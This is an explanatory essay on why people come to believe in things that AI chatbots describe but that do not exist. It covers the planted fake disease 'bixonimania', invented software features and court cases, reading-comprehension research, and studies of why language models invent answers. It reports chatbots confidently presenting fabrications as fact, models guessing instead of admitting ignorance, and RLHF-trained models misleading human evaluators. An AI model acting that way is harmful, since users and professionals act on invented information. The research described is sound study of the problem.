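# How fluent AI explanations lead people to believe in things that do not exist

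## What it means to believe in something an AI made up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, can explain almost anything a person asks about. Some of their explanations describe things that do not exist, such as invented diseases, software features or court cases. These explanations often include causes, parts and consequences, and are written in the same even prose as correct answers. A reader can come away thinking they understand how the thing works and start to act on that belief. Researchers disagree about why people accept such explanations and how readily they do so.

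### Bixonimania

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. The condition supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström had been teaching students where language models get their data, and she wanted to follow a case from a few planted mentions to a "full-blown disease", as she put it in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

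The server Preprints.org received the first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, on 15 April 2024, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next day. Its authors are fictitious, and the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the lying loser". The paper describes a neural network that recognises bixonimania in photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, and in the next sentence calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". But it also contains much of what a doctor would want to know: a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000, a warning that physicians confuse the condition with conjunctivitis, and a treatment with glasses that filter blue light, which reportedly rid most patients of their symptoms in two weeks.

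The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May and reports a randomised trial with "an r-BS design", in the words of its subtitle. "Fifty made-up individuals" sat near a special lamp for up to twelve hours a day over four weeks. Their eyelid pigmentation rose by 15%, against less than 2% in the control group. The effect was supposedly strongest in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z. The real Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin by its response to sunlight, runs from type I to type VI. In both papers, the team credited the funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and to the University of Fellowship of the Ring. In the eyelid-photograph paper, they also thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

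The chatbots' quoted answers present bixonimania as a real condition, with none of this comedy. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot answered that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated the condition as real. Some chatbots also told people to see an ophthalmologist, according to N1 Sarajevo's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026).

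Some of these answers came in reply to questions that already contained the word "bixonimania", which makes such an answer easier to get because the wording implies that the disease exists. When Osmanovic Thunström instead started from symptoms and described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They moved on to hyperpigmentation, and eventually to bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

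At least one chatbot may have answered without seeing the jokes that retellings of the story usually say the chatbots missed. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's reply to 13 April 2024, two days before the first paper reached the server. The article's dates need some care, since it also puts the paper's publication on 15 March, six weeks too early. If the 13 April date is right, Copilot had at most the blog posts to go on. It probably found them through a web search, since a few weeks is very little time for new text to pass through a model's training.

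People also repeated the claim that the disease exists. In November 2024, three dermatologists at a medical college in Mullana, India, published a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles under the eyes, in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In the discussion section of *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second fake paper. They added that research on the mechanism was underway, although the fake paper only calls for such research. The sentence about bixonimania comes at the end of a passage on screen time, where a skin condition blamed on screens fits easily. Among their own patients, average screen time rose with severity, from 3.1 hours in mild cases to 6.6 in severe ones.

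Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation then led chatbots to present the condition as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. That is plausible, but it is her impression, not a measured effect.

The clean-up took about two years. In March 2026 ChatGPT replied to *Nature* that bixonimania "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, Tangermann reports, it replied that the disease was real. On 30 March *Cureus* retracted the dermatologists' article over three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The notice, *Retraction* (2026), appears under the names of Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra and records that all three disagree with the decision. On 10 April Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content". That paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, is now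 listed as *Withdrawn* (2024). The server has also taken down the first fake paper.

The case is good evidence that chatbots supplied a detailed account of a nonexistent disease, but much weaker evidence about what anyone believed. The evidence on the chatbots is a handful of quoted answers, with no measure of how often they gave such answers. No patient who believed in bixonimania appears in these accounts. The only people documented as having repeated the claim are three authors, and their one sentence about it could reflect anything from conviction to citing a source none of them had opened.

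### False facts and invented structures

Blue light has wavelengths of roughly 450 to 495 nanometres, but both fake papers give 500 to 700, which runs from green to red. The wrong range is a false fact, a single wrong value attached to something real, in this case light. An editor could easily correct it, but the disease the papers describe would still not exist. The disease is an invented structure, meaning an entity, mechanism, rule or organisation that an explanation describes but that does not exist.

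Correcting a false detail about something real is different from correcting a belief in something that doesn't exist. In May 2026 the *New York Times* amended an article that had misquoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The reporter had used an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. According to the editors' note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*, the newspaper replaced it with a line from a speech Poilievre really gave. Bixonimania doesn't exist, so there is no correct version to replace it with. The reader has to discard the whole idea, along with whatever they have since based on it.

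A reader of the two papers can infer that an office worker runs a higher risk than a farmhand, that pink eyelids which don't respond to conjunctivitis drops deserve a second look, and that the diagnosis was probably wrong if two weeks of tinted glasses change nothing. Neither paper contains any of these conclusions. The last is the most misleading because it feels like a check, but it only checks whether this patient has bixonimania and assumes that somebody could have it. The dermatologists' remark about research being underway may also have been an inference, since research would be expected on an emerging condition.

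The distinction between a single error and an invented structure is not perfectly sharp, since a wrong date of birth also leads to a few wrong conclusions, such as a wrong age. But the parts of an invented structure support one another, so doubt about one part need not spread to the rest. In December 2024, for example, a Google search for "encanto 2" returned an AI summary at the top of the results that described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. It gave a plot about an older Mirabel and her grandson, named two directors, and said the film was scheduled for release on 25 August 2024. The summary drew on a fan wiki for imaginary sequels. A reader could easily notice that the release date was months in the past, blame an outdated page, and still believe in the film. The journalist Jason Schreier was looking forward to telling his children about it until he scrolled further down the page.

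Schreier's belief lasted a few seconds and had no consequences for him. Users of Soundslice, a music service with a tool for scanning sheet music, acted on theirs. In 2025 Adrian Holovaty, who runs the service, noticed more people trying to import guitar tablature typed out in plain text, which the scanner did not support. ChatGPT's answers had been describing this as a Soundslice feature and sending people there to use it. These users followed the instructions, but an upload takes little effort, so it may show only a willingness to try. The import also failed immediately, whereas a treatment for an imaginary skin condition can seem to work. Pink eyelids often clear up by themselves, and people would credit the glasses.

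Holovaty's company then built the feature, and the description became true. The programmer Steve Yegge has since done this on purpose with Beads, a command-line tool for AI agents. He watched which nonexistent commands the agents tried and kept implementing them until nearly every guess worked. People who own the software can make a false description true this way, but nobody can do the same for a made-up disease or legal precedent.

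Among these cases, invented legal precedents have caused the most harm. In mid-2025 a trial judge issued an order that relied on earlier court decisions that did not exist, and an appeals court had to stop it. An invented decision has parties, a dispute and a holding, which lawyers can apply to the next dispute. Damien Charlotin's database of rulings that confirm AI-invented material in court filings grew from 116 entries in late May 2025 to 168 by early July. The database includes only the inventions that somebody caught, and it doesn't show whether a lawyer believed in a case or never looked at it.

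### Describing what the reader has taken in

A mental model is a person's inner picture of how a thing's parts work together, which they use to predict and explain what it does. The Soundslice users had at least a rough one, in which the scanner imports typed tablature. Readers build mental models from both true and false explanations as an ordinary part of understanding a text.

Fluency and coherence can both affect whether readers believe an explanation. Fluency is how easily a reader gets through a text and takes it in. Coherence is how well the parts of an explanation fit one another, whether or not they fit the world. A text can be fluent without being fully coherent, as the second bixonimania paper shows. It reads smoothly, and its main story is consistent (blue light darkens skin, screens give off blue light, so filters should help), but its details are not. According to the abstract,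 fifty participants were divided between two groups, while the table of participants lists fifty in each. A hurried reader follows the story without checking the numbers. Presentation can also make a text more convincing. When OpenAI released Deep research, an early tool for writing long reports with citations, Willison warned that the headings, references and confident arguments could give the misleading impression of a PhD-level research assistant.

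Confabulation means producing a plausible account with no basis in fact, without intending to deceive. The more common word is "hallucination", but Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, complains that people now apply it to any error, which has made it nearly worthless. The cases above include two kinds of error. ChatGPT confabulated the Soundslice feature, whereas people invented bixonimania and *Encanto 2*, and AI systems repeated what they found without the signs that it was fiction. These are separate faults to someone trying to fix a chatbot, but the difference matters little to the reader, because the answer looks the same on the screen.

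Reliance is adopting an AI system's answer or advice, and overreliance is adopting it when it is wrong. Both words describe what people do, and a person can over-rely without having much of a mental model. A patient who buys tinted glasses because a chatbot recommended them for bixonimania has over-relied, but may have no idea what blue light is supposed to do to an eyelid. Another patient might know the whole supposed mechanism and never buy anything. Most experiments measure whether people accept a wrong answer. Few test whether people have learned the explanation behind it, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

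### Four accounts of why people believe it

Suppose ChatGPT wrongly tells a guitarist that Soundslice can import typed tablature, and the guitarist uploads a page of it. One account is that the answer read smoothly and coherently, and the guitarist mistook that for a sign that it was correct. Another is that people stop judging once they have an answer, so the guitarist never asked whether the feature existed. A third is that the fault lies with the chatbot, and the guitarist reasoned sensibly from past experience, since it is usually right about software and gives no sign when it isn't. The last is that readers mostly weigh arguments well, and the guitarist would be an exception because they had nothing to check the answer against.

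Osmanovic Thunström interprets her experiment as showing that people "have forgotten to be skeptical" when information comes to them so easily. Her view is mainly that people stop judging, though "so easily" also hints at the first account.

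## How a reader builds a mental model from an explanation

The four accounts give different reasons why the guitarist believed ChatGPT's answer, but in all of them the guitarist understood it first. To understand an explanation, readers work out the claim in each sentence, connect the claims, fill in what the writer left out, and form a picture of the thing described. In doing so, they can come to believe that the thing exists even if no sentence states that it does.

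### From sentences to a picture

In *Comprehension*, a survey of research on reading, the psychologists Kintsch and Rawson describe several levels of processing. Readers recognise the words and work out the grammar. They extract propositions, which are single claims, from the sentences, link those that concern the same thing, and group them under broader topics. The claims and topics together make up the textbase, the meaning the text itself expresses. Readers then combine the textbase with their own knowledge to form a situation model, a mental model of what the text describes. Kintsch and Rawson use the levels for convenience and don't claim that the mind stores each one separately.

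An instructional text about the heart illustrates the difference between a textbase and a mental model. Two of its sentences explain that blood can pass from the atria to the ventricles through openings in the walls between them, and that these openings, the valves, work like one-way trapdoors. A reader who had only the textbase could recite both sentences and would know that they were about valves. But to work out anything about how the heart functions, the reader also has to know that it has two halves, each with an atrium above a ventricle, which these sentences don't mention. Two people can therefore remember a text equally well even if only one of them has a mental model of its subject, so experimenters who want to know what readers have learned need to ask questions that go beyond the wording.

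Readers usually form a mental picture of a described scene quickly. People who read that a turtle sat on a log while a fish swam beneath the log know immediately that the turtle was above the fish. They could work this out from a rule about positions, but most can see it in the scene they have imagined. They forget the wording sooner than the scene, losing a sentence's grammatical structure as they process the sentences that follow. Someone who later remembers that the turtle was above the fish may not know whether they read this or inferred it.

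Readers also have to decide what a text is mainly about, and its wording influences them. In an experiment by Surber that Kintsch and Rawson describe, people more often listed a concept as a main topic when the text kept using the same label for it, whether or not the topic was important. A chatbot's answer that repeats the name "bixonimania" in every other sentence may well make a reader remember the disease in the same way. But Surber tested which topics people recalled, not whether they believed in them.

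### Filling the gaps

No writer spells out everything, so readers infer some of what is missing. If Fred parks his car and locks the door, readers assume it is the car's door because they know that cars have doors. Kintsch and Rawson describe this kind of inference as fast and largely automatic. Other inferences take effort, and readers often skip them. Many people who read that Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim don't work out that Fred is taller than Tim. Readers also infer causes more readily than effects. When a story mentions gathering clouds and then a downpour, they conclude that the clouds brought the rain, but they don't necessarily expect rain when they read only about the clouds.

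*The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) proposes an explanation of how people find the right inferences so quickly. In the construction phase of its construction–integration model, readers make many inferences in parallel, including irrelevant ones. In the integration phase, the inferences that fit together stay active and the irrelevant ones quickly drop out (Kintsch, 2005). For example, the word "queue" in an explanation of some software might briefly bring to mind people at a bus stop, until the surrounding words leave only the computing sense.

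Integration favours whatever fits the rest of the text and the reader's knowledge, and a false claim can fit both. Richter and Singer (2017) therefore add a third process, validation, in which readers check what they read. They also point to evidence that readers often fail to revise their mental model when they should.

Even a conscientious reader has little to check an invented structure against, because people usually ask for explanations of subjects they don't know. Kintsch and Rawson write that readers of an unfamiliar subject have to search deliberately for any knowledge that might be relevant, and that without this effort they learn nothing they can use. If the structure is invented, a reader who searches will find real knowledge about similar things. Somebody reading about the invented disease bixonimania may know that long hours at a screen tire the eyes and that light causes some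 skin conditions. Both facts make the disease easier to picture. The effort that helps people learn from a good textbook could therefore give them a more detailed picture of something imaginary.

### What a sentence takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. "The scheduler delayed your report" asserts that something delayed the report and presupposes that there is a scheduler. The usual test is to deny the sentence and see what it still takes for granted. "The scheduler didn't delay your report" still presupposes a scheduler, so a sceptical reader can reject the claim about the delay and still believe that the scheduler exists.

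When a statement presupposes something people didn't know, they usually accept it and carry on. Philosophers of language call this accommodation. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the airport, her listeners accept that she has a sister. This is normally sensible because she would know, and conversation would be very slow if people had to establish that each thing existed before mentioning it. A chatbot's instructions encourage the same response. ChatGPT's directions for uploading tablature to Soundslice presupposed that the scanner could read it, and a user busy following the steps had little reason to question that.

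A single word in a question can affect what people report having seen. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment that she and Guido Zanni ran with 100 students, who watched a short film of an accident involving several cars and immediately afterwards filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Of the six questions that mattered to the experiment, three asked about things in the film and three about things that weren't in it. For half the students these six questions began "Did you see a", as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and for the other half "Did you see the". Students who got "the" were more likely to report seeing things that weren't in the film.

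The students in Loftus and Zanni's study had just watched the film, so they could check the question's presupposition against their own memory. Somebody reading about unfamiliar software has no such memory, so the effect could be stronger, although Loftus and Zanni didn't test that. The study also measured only the students' answers. A student who ticked "yes" may have pictured a broken headlight, or may just have assumed there was a reason for the question.

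### Errors that readers overlook or repair

Readers miss some errors even when they know enough to catch them. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Moses is also an Old Testament figure, so he fits the question closely enough that people concentrate on the number and overlook the false presupposition that he took animals aboard.

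Sometimes readers go further and replace what they read with something more sensible. In 1979 the psychologists Peter Wason and Shuli Reich studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Most people take it to mean that head injuries always need attention. But "No missile is too small to be banned" means that all missiles should be banned, however small, so by the same grammar, the first sentence means that all head injuries should be ignored, however trivial. Fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted it correctly, and the wrong reading still feels natural even after someone explains the right one.

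Researchers disagree about the cause. One view is that the sentence's several negative elements may overload people's working memory, so they fall back on what they know about head injuries. Another is that people treat the sentence as a slip and work out what the writer probably meant, as they would with a typing error. On either view the result is usually helpful, and readers of this sentence end up with the right opinion about head injuries.

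Overlooking oddities in this way is risky when a structure is invented, because the oddities are the best clue that something is wrong. A dermatologist who saw Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z in the second bixonimania paper could have stopped trusting it there. A reader who only half remembered the scale might have assumed that it had more types than they thought. Nobody has tested how readers of that paper interpreted the passage, and the illusions above concern single sentences about familiar matters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

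### A made-up example

Suppose a company has a program that produces sales reports overnight. One morning a report is missing, and an employee who has never seen the code asks a chatbot why. The program, the question and the following answer are all made up for illustration:

> Your report is late because the scheduler has moved it to the retry queue. The queue holds failed reports until the database is less busy and then runs them again. It takes the oldest first, so a large report from yesterday can delay yours.

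The program is a single script that goes through the reports in alphabetical order and skips any that fail. It has no scheduler or retry queue. The employee doesn't know this and could form the following beliefs.

| How the belief arises | What the employee now believes |
|---|---|
| The answer asserts it | The scheduler moved this report to the retry queue, which is why it is late. The queue runs failed reports again when the database is less busy. It takes the oldest first. A large report from yesterday can cause a delay. |
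| The answer presupposes it | There is a scheduler. There is a retry queue. |
| The employee infers it | This report failed the first time. The database was too busy when it failed. The report will arrive without anyone doing anything. |

An employee can combine the first two sentences to infer that the report failed, which happens to be true. The harm comes from the false belief that the report will arrive by itself, because the employee will wait for a report that the script has already skipped. The research on clouds and rain suggests that readers should be less likely to make this prediction than to infer the earlier failure. But an employee who needs the report has a strong reason to make it.

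Rereading the answer would not expose any of these false beliefs, because the employee could only check whether its parts agree, and they do. If the last sentence had read "newest first", a careful reader could have noticed that yesterday's report would wait behind today's. But the obvious response would be to correct the order and go on believing in the queue. To find out that there is no queue, the employee would have to look at the code or ask somebody who knows it.

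### Why it feels like understanding

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding. He treats understanding as an ability. A person who understands a machine can correctly infer what would happen if part of it were different. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something, and it is useful because it tells people when they can stop looking for more information. The employee has this feeling and can even answer questions about what would have happened on a quieter night, but the answers describe a program that does not exist.

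In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people can easily feel they understand how something works without being able to explain it. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the design in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski adds that participants rated their original understanding again after each of these stages. The ratings fell, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known. Across two of the studies the drop was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

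Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain them, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, for film plots or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for the whole effect. They suggested several causes. People may confuse levels of explanation, so that someone who knows what a car's brakes do feels that they also know how the brake lines and pads work. They may also mistake what they can see by looking at an object for what they remember about it. And they seldom have to explain anything in full, or know what a complete explanation would look like, so they rarely find out how much they don't understand.

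Part of the illusion may come from people misunderstanding the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people first rate how well they know what a device is for, and only later discover that the experimenter meant its inner workings. They had 83 students rate their understanding of a list of devices and then explain a zipper and a manual air pump. When the instructions for the first rating asked specifically about physical and mechanical workings, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the confusion. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. There is also evidence that explaining how a zipper works lowers people's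 ratings of how well they understand snow, which suggests that some of the drop in ratings after explaining a device is a general loss of confidence.

These objections make the illusion smaller, but they also describe how the employee can go wrong, by feeling that they understand the retry queue because they know what it is for. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that laypeople's explanations are generally coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists' may not be so different. If so, a sketchy understanding of an imaginary queue won't feel unusual to someone whose understanding of a real refrigerator is also sketchy. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. It predicts, without measurements, that the illusion will grow as such answers become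 easier to get.

In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, people write out how something works, which reveals the steps they can't supply. The procedure is limited when the explanation is invented, because an employee who had memorised the chatbot's three sentences could write out every step it gave and might see no reason to lower their rating.

Their participants were also rating knowledge they already had. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested people on texts they had just read, which is closer to reading a chatbot's answer. They gave 94 students short texts on the Black Death, currency devaluation and political media. In two of the three texts each student read, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The students knew there could be contradictions, had seen examples in a practice text, and had to search for them. After each text they rated their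 understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but still rated their understanding 3 or 4.

The texts varied in length and in how they phrased the contradiction. The text on political media, for example, first described erratic changes in public opinion. In one version, the next sentence explained "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In the other, the next sentence ended with the stability as a new conclusion.

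| Length of text | Illusions when the contradiction was phrased as already known | Illusions when it was phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 6% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | 23% | 51% |

In the worst condition, 29 of 47 students missed the contradiction, and 24 of those 29 said they had understood the text well. So did 16 of the 18 who found it. Confidence was therefore a poor way to tell the two groups apart, although a student who spots a contradiction may reasonably claim to have understood the text.

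Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of phrasing to how readers connect sentences. A phrase such as "this stability" makes readers look back for what it refers to, and in this case they found an earlier statement of the opposite. When information looks new, readers add it to the mental model they already have. This seems to conflict with the headlight experiment, in which "the" made people more likely to accept something false. The results probably differ because of what people find when they look back. A reader who looks for an earlier mention of "the retry queue" finds nothing that contradicts it, and so adds a queue to the model.

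Readers found contradictions even harder to notice when they had to infer one of the conflicting claims. In an earlier, unpublished study, Glenberg and colleagues gave 24 people a 1,600-word text in which a late sentence contradicted an unstated conclusion that readers could have drawn. 92% were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage. In a second version, 95% were confident, and in interviews afterwards nobody reported noticing the problem.

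Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume by default that they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. This saves them the effort of repeatedly testing themselves, but it also means that a smooth explanation of something imaginary may never prompt them to check their understanding. The experiment measured how well people thought they had understood a text, not whether they believed it, so it doesn't show whether readers treat smoothness as a sign of truth.

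Judging their own comprehension accurately wouldn't protect readers either. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) explains that researchers can measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, by comparing readers' confidence with their test scores. The employee could be confident, get full marks on a test of how the retry queue works, and so count as well calibrated.

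## Why language models explain things that are not there

The retry queue in the sales-report example was made up for illustration, but real chatbots invent things even when asked much shorter questions. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Anthropic's Claude described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. According to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, an earlier version of Claude had suggested the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

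The question assumes that the letters stand for something the chatbot could name, just as a request to explain a disease assumes that the disease exists. A person who had never heard of PGGB could say so. Whether a language model says so depends on its training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions.

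### Predicting plausible text

In ordinary writing, a request for an explanation is usually followed by one, so a model that predicts text well will tend to supply one when asked. Some of these explanations will be false even if all its training text was true, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves for an idealised model.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose somebody mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones and uses the model to sort them, accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The number of sorting mistakes sets a lower limit on how often the model writes something false:

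$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of the mixed statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements it could plausibly produce. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and pretraining tends to keep it small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is also small. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can only guess when sorting the dates, and it gets about half wrong. Twice a half is one, so almost every date it writes will be false. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

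Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models make few errors in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns that recur constantly. They also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since the text repeats them so often.

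The theory concerns isolated facts, but the same contrast may explain why invented structures read so well. Descriptions of public bodies have a familiar form, with a name, a purpose and a list of services, and models are trained on thousands of examples. Whether a particular bureau exists is an isolated fact, so a model can learn the form of an explanation thoroughly and still lack true information to fill it.

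Models have often made up references, which the theory does not explain well. Published articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should be facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is just less reliable than a database for storing a list of titles.

Whether invention is unavoidable depends partly on what counts as an error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that somebody could easily build a system that never invents anything, by combining a database of answers with a calculator and making it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible, because a system that says "I don't know" fails to match the true answer but doesn't invent one.

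### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training removes many false answers, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that others remain because of how researchers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

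In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues measured how this scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, first in the usual way and then with the safeguard, which had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

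| Model | Correct | Correct with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the safer version lower. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

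This is good evidence about which version ranks higher on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the models learned to guess because of leaderboards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Changing the stated rules didn't fully stop the guessing. When the instructions set stakes equivalent to losing three points for each wrong answer and the check wasn't used, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

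Models seem to have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a model can invent an answer despite having this information. The researchers traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. When a question named somebody the model knew well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a separate signal for familiar names suppressed this default and let the model answer. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but when the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

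The signal can also misfire without any interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The model then produces a plausible answer. Anthropic studied people's names, but if other terms work similarly, a model could be more likely to explain an imaginary part of a program with an ordinary name, like "scheduler", than one with a strange name.

### Training on human approval

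Developers also train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this preference. A plausible invention can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy.

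Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. They compared one language model's answers before and after RLHF on two tasks, answering questions and writing programs, where a computer could establish the right answer. They recruited expert evaluators through universities and the freelance site Upwork to judge which answers were correct. To calculate how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, they counted only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, one version might have looked more persuasive just because it failed on trickier problems.

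"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF", a 2024 paper, found that training a model on human feedback raised people's approval of its answers by more than its accuracy justified. People also accepted wrong answers more often after the training. The paper calls this "unintended sophistry" because nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. The study measured whether people accepted wrong answers, so it doesn't establish whether they also learned a false account of how a program worked. Developers have also changed their training methods since then.

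### Rules for random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models invent structure in number series. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers chose number series because everything needed to answer is in the question, so the test does not depend on a model's knowledge of a subject. They gave five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked for the regularity in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed a rule with one number slightly off, and 200 were random, though in half of these the numbers always increased. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each answer fitted the numbers.

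All five models explained every series that rose by a constant amount. For the 100 series with no order, only 26.8% of answers were acceptable. An acceptable answer either said that the series was random or gave a rule that fitted all five numbers. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This gives the second number, because 54 reversed is 45, and adding 29 makes 74. But it fails on the third, because 74 reversed is 47, and subtracting 29 makes 18, not 24. Other invented rules used atomic numbers, tarot and telephone country codes.

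The wording of the request accounted for much of this, because "Explain the regularity" implies that there is one. In a second run, Ishikawa and colleagues added a sentence allowing the models to answer that the series was random.

| Model | Answered "random", original request | Answered "random", when told it was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% |
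| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% |

Four of the models could evidently give the right answer but mostly didn't until the request allowed them to answer "random". Gemini's results changed little, so permission isn't always enough. The models also did worse on series that were almost regular. Even with permission, only 54% of their answers were acceptable for series that rose by a constant amount except for one number, compared with 78% for random series. Given 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, o3 answered in the original run that each number was eight more than the last, although the final step is seven. This matters outside mathematics because invented structures there usually resemble real ones closely.

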